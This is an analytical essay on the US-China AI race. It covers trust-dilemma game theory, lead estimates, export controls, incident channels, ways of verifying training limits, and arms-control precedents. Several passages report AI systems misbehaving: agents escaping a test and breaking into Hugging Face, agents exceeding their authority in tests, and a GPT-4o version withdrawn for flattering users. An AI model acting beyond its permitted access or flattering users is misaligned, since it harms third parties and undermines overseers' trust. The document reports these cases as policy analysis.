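In a *security dilemma*, the steps a state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state responds in kind, which alarms the first. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the standard account, traced the problem to doubt about intentions. A state that can't tell whether its neighbour's new weapons are for attack or defence will assume the worst, and both can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

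AI makes this doubt hard to remove. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that states could count each other's missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in private code, data and computing clusters.

The dilemma begins with the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that for this to happen, military power would have to jump so fast that no rival could catch up, and the system would have to break nuclear deterrence, under which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AI could break deterrence, because nobody could rehearse a strike that must destroy every enemy weapon at once, and the defender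 could use decoys or find other ways to deliver a bomb. But Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of such a strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is impossible.

A government that holds this belief has reason to distrust whatever its rival does with AI, including offers to slow down. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. When states distrust each other in this way, they learn less from each other's failures, because a rival's warning about a dangerous training method looks like a trick.

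A government that suspects its rivals presses its developers to hurry, which leaves less time before deployment and draws staff and chips away from safety. As the work then becomes secret, outside researchers can no longer test the systems, and employees cannot publish what went wrong. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security may keep talented people from joining the project.

Military priorities affect whose values a developer builds into an AI system. A system for a defence ministry has to serve the ministry's commanders first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A government that expects a war has a reason to leave such principles out, because it wants obedience. Tomasik expected such a system to ignore the rival's citizens, but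 the government's own citizens might not have much say in the system's values either.

Finally, a secret project gets less review. Few people know enough to object, and those who do usually work for the project. This makes it harder to reach decisions through a process that affected people could accept. It also makes the project harder to stop, since a leader who has told the public that national survival depends on winning will find it hard to halt over a test result.

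States sometimes improve safety during an arms race. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s, during its arms race with the Soviet Union, because it feared unauthorised use. A military has the same reason to want control over its AI. But wanting control may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, whereas engineers already knew how to build a lock.

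Kreps even argues that going faster could make states safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is the long wait before AGI, when no state knows how far the others have got, and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten that period. But her argument assumes that governments can see each other's test results and the scale of their training, and she concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. If rivalry leads to secrecy, a race would prolong the uncertainty she wants to end.

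### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that states competing to build superintelligence face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who favour racing and argue that these lead to a trust dilemma.

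If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, a state that lost control of it would be as helpless as one whose rival built it first. A jump in capability fast enough to leave every rival behind would also leave little time to learn how to control the new system. A rival that saw the jump coming might attack the data centres first. Tighter security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep pace by spying. Even a successful project could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people who controlled the system would be as powerful at home as abroad.

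The following payoffs describe a trust dilemma between two states, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both states to hold back, because either would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to racing. It is also an equilibrium for both to race, because either would drop from 2 to 0 by switching to holding back. Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good for A when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

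Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back, even if A is certain that B won't race. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting B no longer gives A a reason to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to joint restraint and 1 to joint racing. Their printed table seems to swap the other two payoffs, but their argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. With those values, a state should hold back if there is at least a 1/9 chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

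Another example in the same paper shows how easily the result can change. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China building superintelligence fell below 10%.

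The dispute over racing is therefore partly about how hard alignment is. A government that thinks alignment is easy and a rival's victory intolerable will value racing alone at 5, and no amount of trust will persuade it to hold back. A government that expects to lose control of any AI it builds in a hurry will value racing alone at 3 or lower.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and expects China to pursue it. If somebody is going to build it anyway, he argues, the important questions are who builds it first and how far ahead they are. A state that is two months ahead cannot stop to fix a dangerous fault, but one that is two years ahead can use some of its lead to work on alignment. A large lead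 also helps in negotiations, because a rival that knows it will lose has more reason to accept a deal.

The 2013 race model supports the argument about time. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, while a lead of 0.6 gives 0.75. Unlike proposals for joint restraint, the argument still works if the rival cheats. If one state's values will shape the world's most powerful system, there is also a case for preferring a state with elections and independent courts.

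When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, objected to state regulation and to proposals that the government approve frontier models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, Trump said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

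Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the leader can give up part of it to work on safety, whereas Sacks sees safety checks as a way to lose the lead. Only Aschenbrenner's argument gives people who care about alignment a reason to support racing, and it works only if the lead is long enough and the leader is willing to use it for safety.

### How large the lead is

Most estimates put the United States six to eight months ahead of China in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that the United States should not sacrifice safety to stay ahead.

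Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

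Some reports may describe a near tie because both countries' models score close to the maximum on the tests used, which then can't show how far apart the models are. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had largely closed. Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web coding, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored only 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

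Part of China's speed comes from following the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. This compute advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through *distillation*, which means training their models on the answers of stronger ones.

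If US developers kept their new models private for another six months, Chinese developers would have six months' fewer models to learn from through distillation, so the US lead might hardly shrink. Limits on compute would shrink the lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably wouldn't eliminate it. This challenges the assumption that each month of caution shortens the lead by a month. However, the evidence on distillation is thin, and the argument doesn't apply to rivals that steal unreleased models.

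### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

No single US developer has the full seven-month national lead, because US developers are close to one another in capability. On Epoch AI's capability index, the models that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released between 18 November and 11 December 2025 scored 154, 150 and 152, while the best Chinese models scored about 145. An American developer that paused for three months would probably fall behind other American developers long before a Chinese one caught up. A common domestic rule would let all the US developers use the national lead. Without such a rule, the Δ in Δ/e is a few weeks for each company.

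Developers have used some of the lead to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and its current safety policy makes pausing depend on having a significant lead, as one would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument. But the delay followed a series of incidents, which may explain it better than the lead does.

The record on testing is less encouraging. The United States stayed ahead of China while OpenAI reportedly cut its safety tests from months to days. Miles Brundage, who wrote the paper on corner-cutting in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes a similar trend across frontier developers. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its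 users.

Another problem is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Their implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will never judge its lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

### Chip export controls

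The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Supporters of strict controls hope to preserve America's advantage in compute and therefore its lead in AI. Amodei argues that a larger lead would give democracies "breathing room" to slow down.

But export controls may also raise enmity, which lowers safety in the 2013 model. The leader's safety depends on its rival's enmity rather than its own, because the team that is behind decides whether to overtake. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.4 and its rival's enmity is 0.8, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If controls widen the lead to 0.5 but raise the rival's enmity to 1, safety is still 0.5. Controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase the rival's enmity.

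Nobody has measured how US export controls affect enmity between the United States and China, but China resents them. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened the controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons. The retaliation suggests that the controls make China less likely to cooperate, though it doesn't show that China has become more willing to risk an AI disaster.

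Controls may also weaken over time. They give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, and they do not prevent distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%, but Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

On balance, the case that controls improve safety is stronger when a government says in advance how it will use the extra time. If a rival sees only a growing lead and hears officials promise to win, it has little reason to think the time will go to safety.

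### Replies to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate everyone else, and argue that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much less risk. If they are right, a state gains less from racing while others hold back than advocates of racing think, and the situation looks more like a trust dilemma.

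In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the claim, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. The claim holds only if a lead would last, the rules seriously slow innovation, and the gain in security outweighs the loss of oversight, but he argues that none of these is true.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Capabilities do spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. But a country can stay ahead even if others soon copy each advance, as long as it keeps making new ones. The seven-month average lead since 2023 suggests that the United States has done so.

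On innovation, Abiri points to companies that say clear rules help them plan, and to research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. This is good evidence against the claim that all regulation is a handicap. It is less relevant to a rule meant to slow development, because such a rule fails if developers go just as fast.

Abiri's argument about security is the most persuasive. A country that removes safeguards to gain speed makes its systems easier for rivals and terrorists to misuse. His examples include disinformation, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and, in the long run, AGI that nobody can control. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at AI companies and could accept much of this argument, so it is a stronger objection to Sacks's position than to his.

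### Race rhetoric and China's stated aims

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They think the rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes each side expect hostility and encourages haste.

Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but he still worried that competition would tempt militaries to deploy systems without enough testing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence for a decisive advantage. He warned that American claims that it was could become self-fulfilling by persuading China that it had to join in.

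The rhetoric is also useful to those who use it. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that year, supporters argued that the country would lose to China without it. Politicians can use cruder language. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports warnings from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks that China is eroding America's lead.

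China's documents describe both ambition and cooperation. Its 2017 national AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That is a goal of economic and scientific leadership, and the plan does not describe a race to superintelligence. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should remain under human control and that every country has an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, an objection aimed at policies like the US chip controls.

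At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. Calls for openness suit a country that is behind, so they don't prove that China would slow down if it were ahead. American promises to use a lead for safety don't prove that the United States would do so, either.

### A race that began with a mistake

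The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how an arms race can grow out of an error. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated how many long-range missiles it was building. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that it could have 500 within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. By that autumn, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

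The mistaken belief that a missile race was under way helped to start one. The American build-up continued after the mistake was corrected, and the Air Force and its supporters in Congress still wanted many more missiles. The Soviet Union was now far behind, which was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. By about 1970 it had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

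Similar mistakes are possible in AI because people on both sides can gain from overstating China's progress. A Chinese developer may do so to attract customers, and an American company may do so to get lighter regulation or more government support. Qian adds that Americans often mistake China's resources for capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into an AI lead. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, though many people expect such researchers to take their skills home.

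Independent tests such as CAISI's can correct some of these errors, as satellite photographs did in 1961. But CAISI tested a model that DeepSeek had released to the public. A secret government project would release no model to test, and a frightened rival would be most likely to imagine a project of that kind.

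## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither limits what American or Chinese developers may build. To agree on a limit, each state would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel came out of talks between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out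 that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the more recent September talks the countries' first AI dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames its end mainly on how the governments had staffed it.

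Bessent described the new dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. These exchanges could help developers learn from each other's failures. But there is no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

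Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the outcome differ. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), a Czech news article, notes that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems.

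Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when they would start or how they would apply. The military promise is almost as vague, since an officer who approved 500 targets in one minute would arguably be "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

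The guardrails could still become a limit on development, but Trump's earlier remarks make that unlikely. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks Trump is less able to keep his promises to Xi now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

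### What an incident channel can do

If AI agents escaped from an American developer's test and broke into Chinese power companies, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American data centres. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation. With a direct channel, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack and tell China how to block it.

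A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the explanation alone proves little. Technical details are more convincing, because a real attacker would not want to reveal how to stop its attack. Suppose China at first thinks there is a 40% chance that the attack is deliberate. It believes the United States would send useful details after 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks. If the details arrive, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to

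(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 14%.

If they don't arrive, it rises to about 73%. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even when a government is silent because it doesn't yet know what happened. According to its own report, OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack.

The Moscow–Washington hotline is the usual precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so their governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It carried text rather than speech, which gave both sides time to translate and think. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing, so that Soviet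 commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have published no such rule for AI. For such a rule to work, they would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

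The hotline made war through misunderstanding less likely, but it did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and 40,000 by the mid-1980s. An AI channel could also work well without slowing a race between the countries using it.

### Checking a limit on training

To limit development, states would need *verification*, or checks that each party to an agreement does what it promised. Akash Wasil and colleagues examine ten ways to do this in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some, such as satellite images, need no permission from the suspected state, while others require access to its buildings or changes to its chips. Many proposals focus on compute because code is easy to copy and hide, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

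The first step is to count the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so production and sales records show roughly how many each country should have. If a country has bought 100,000 and can account for only 80,000, the other 20,000 may be in a secret data centre. A state can evade the count by smuggling chips, making its own or renting them abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. Outsiders can make rough estimates today, but there is no international register of chips.

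The next step is to find the data centres. A site with 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2024 uses about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to track the largest sites. This works well for large new sites, but a state could evade it by spreading chips across many small sites or putting them inside existing factories.

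Response times could also help to show where chips are. If a chip answers a coded message from a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its secret key and having another machine answer. In 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that uses response times to locate chips. An agreement would have to make something like it compulsory and much harder to tamper with.

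Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are used for, because a data centre running a model for customers looks much the same from outside as one training a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to tell them apart in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and developers would keep detailed records of their training runs. Inspectors would later sample chips at random and repeat parts of the recorded runs to check that they produced the snapshots. A snapshot that matched no declared run would suggest that the developer had cheated.

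The sample can be small. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, and each of those chips had saved a snapshot, inspectors who examined 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would not find a run on unregistered chips, so Shavit's method depends on an accurate count. A state could also tamper with the chips to save false snapshots. The method is not ready for use. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could eventually back each other up in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but find that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test most of the technology.

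Inspectors inside a data centre could look for undeclared equipment, check seals and question the staff. A state can evade them by delaying their visit or keeping secret work away from the places they may enter. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme, whose extent they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections of data centres are feasible today, but states would have to let foreigners near valuable secrets. Even METR's employees inside Anthropic, whom the company invited, may not see model architecture.

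Whistleblowers can reveal what physical checks miss, such as a new training method or an order to falsify records. Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and some employees of American developers already speak to journalists. A state can make whistleblowing much harder by telling each employee very little and threatening to imprison anyone who talks. Other governments would also struggle to tell an honest defector from one who is lying.

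Checks on compute become less useful as training methods improve. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

### How much detection is enough

Verification can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose that cheating gains a state 10 if nobody notices and costs it 40 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth

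10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p.

This is zero when p is 20%, so a state has nothing to gain by cheating if detection is at least that likely. If the state keeps the gain of 10 even when caught, cheating is worth 10 − 40p, and the required probability rises to 25%.

False alarms also raise the required probability. If inspectors wrongly punish an honest state with probability q, that state expects to lose 40q. In the first version of the example, p must then be at least 0.2 + 0.8q, so a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the minimum from 20% to 28%.

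Several weak methods may be enough together. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But the methods may not be independent, since hiding a bunker well could make all three fail.

These figures look reassuring only because the gain from cheating is small. If a state believes that secretly building superintelligence would gain it 1,000, and being caught would still lose it 40, the chance of detection has to be about 96% to deter it. Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, inspections only need to reassure each state that its rival is holding back.

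### Three larger designs

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and monitored runs above 10²². Owners would also have to let the coalition monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at a typical speed, so a group that kept its cluster within that limit could not do much damage quickly.

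Better training methods could eventually make even small runs dangerous, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is the weakest part of the draft, because researchers can work on training methods with only a few chips, and governments would have to watch a great many of them to stop that work. Without the ban, however, the limit on training would become less effective every year.

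A second design is an international agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment of the most capable ones. Permanent staff could build expertise, and a state might trust their findings more than a rival's accusations. An agency could also enforce a treaty such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, or begin with safety standards that states find easier to accept.

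But an agency cannot force a great power to comply. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after inspectors had reported its violations, and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agency would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, the two states best able to ignore it. The United States already objects to the idea. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance".

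The third design needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence by threat of sabotage, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that something like this deterrence already exists, because data centres are easy to attack, and that states should make the threat clearer.

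A state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the danger was obvious. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, but here a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether the project was about to succeed. If it acted too early, it could start a war over an ordinary training run, and if it waited, it could be too late to stop the project. The threat of sabotage would also give each state a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which would make verification harder.

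A treaty would limit the race most directly but would require the most from the two governments. Threatening sabotage requires the least trust but carries the greatest risk of war. An agency with modest powers is probably the easiest to start with, though on its own it would do little to slow a determined state.

### The arms-control record

Great powers have rarely agreed to give up a technology they badly wanted. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers but set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already fitting several warheads to one missile, and the Soviet Union followed, so both arsenals kept growing under the agreement. Similarly, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain obeyed the 1963 treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but kept testing underground, which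 it allowed.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further and banned a whole class of weapons, but it gave no one a right to routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

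Agreements have worked better where states could count and inspect what they had banned. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. Agreements may also have helped limit the number of states with nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. But this is probably due in large part to American security guarantees and pressure on allies.

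This record cannot show how much the agreements achieved, because states tend to sign agreements they would find easy to keep. For example, the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it thought they had little military use.

States can count data centres much as they counted missiles, but a small team can hide research on AI training methods as easily as a laboratory can hide work on anthrax. AI is also worth far more to an economy than missiles or biological weapons, so states will be more reluctant to limit it. An agreement has the best chance where a system endangers its owner. In 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the strongest AI agents keep exceeding their authority in tests, governments may come to see their own agents as a danger too.

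## How global turbulence affects alignment work

Only stable governments can make agreements like these and keep them. Safety research also needs stability because it depends on steady funding, access to chips, travel between countries, and officials with time to read the results. Political instability can deprive researchers of all of these even if nobody chooses to take a risk with AI.

### Turbulence as a risk factor

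A war between great powers could make a later catastrophe more likely without killing everyone itself. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this an *existential risk factor* in *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers can estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease.

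Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and guesses that ruling out great-power war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, from 16.7% to 15%. That difference is far larger than the 1 in 10,000 he gives for all natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Since he attributes most of the total to unaligned AI, his guess about war probably depends heavily on how war would affect AI development. His estimates for war and AI also can't be added together, because a catastrophe caused by an AI system that a country rushed to build during a war would count under both.

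Dafoe considers the reverse effect, that AI may cause turbulence by reducing workers' share of income or deepening political polarisation. He groups great-power war separately, partly because AI could make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. If both Ord and Dafoe are right, AI could unsettle politics, and unsettled politics could weaken the work needed to make the next systems safe. In a mild example on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

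In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik asks how a disaster would change politics if humanity survived it. He cites a 2008 survey in which the median respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing more than a million people and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. Most disasters would therefore leave survivors who still had to decide how to build AI. Tomasik thinks that wars make states more hostile and less careful, and that they also tend to speed up technology through large public investments.

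Tomasik's main worry is the loss of *compromise*, in which groups with different values share influence over the future instead of fighting for all of it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he lists social stability among the conditions that encourage compromise. Because today's politics is peaceful by historical standards, he thinks a random disruption is more likely to make it worse than better.

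If developers are likely to build superintelligence within a few decades, humanity may not have time to recover from a disaster first, and the disaster could affect who builds the AI and how carefully. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, describes a different view, held by some people who care about the very long term, that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its long-term prospects much the same. That view is more convincing for a disaster in a world without advanced AI.

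### How instability reaches safety researchers

A crisis uses up officials' attention. In 2018 and 2019, the British government paused some of its planning for an influenza pandemic so that staff could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Covid-19 arrived a few months later. AI policy is similarly vulnerable because few officials understand frontier AI, and a government would want the same people to help with a major cyberattack or a war. While they were busy with that, a developer's warning about a dangerous system could go unread.

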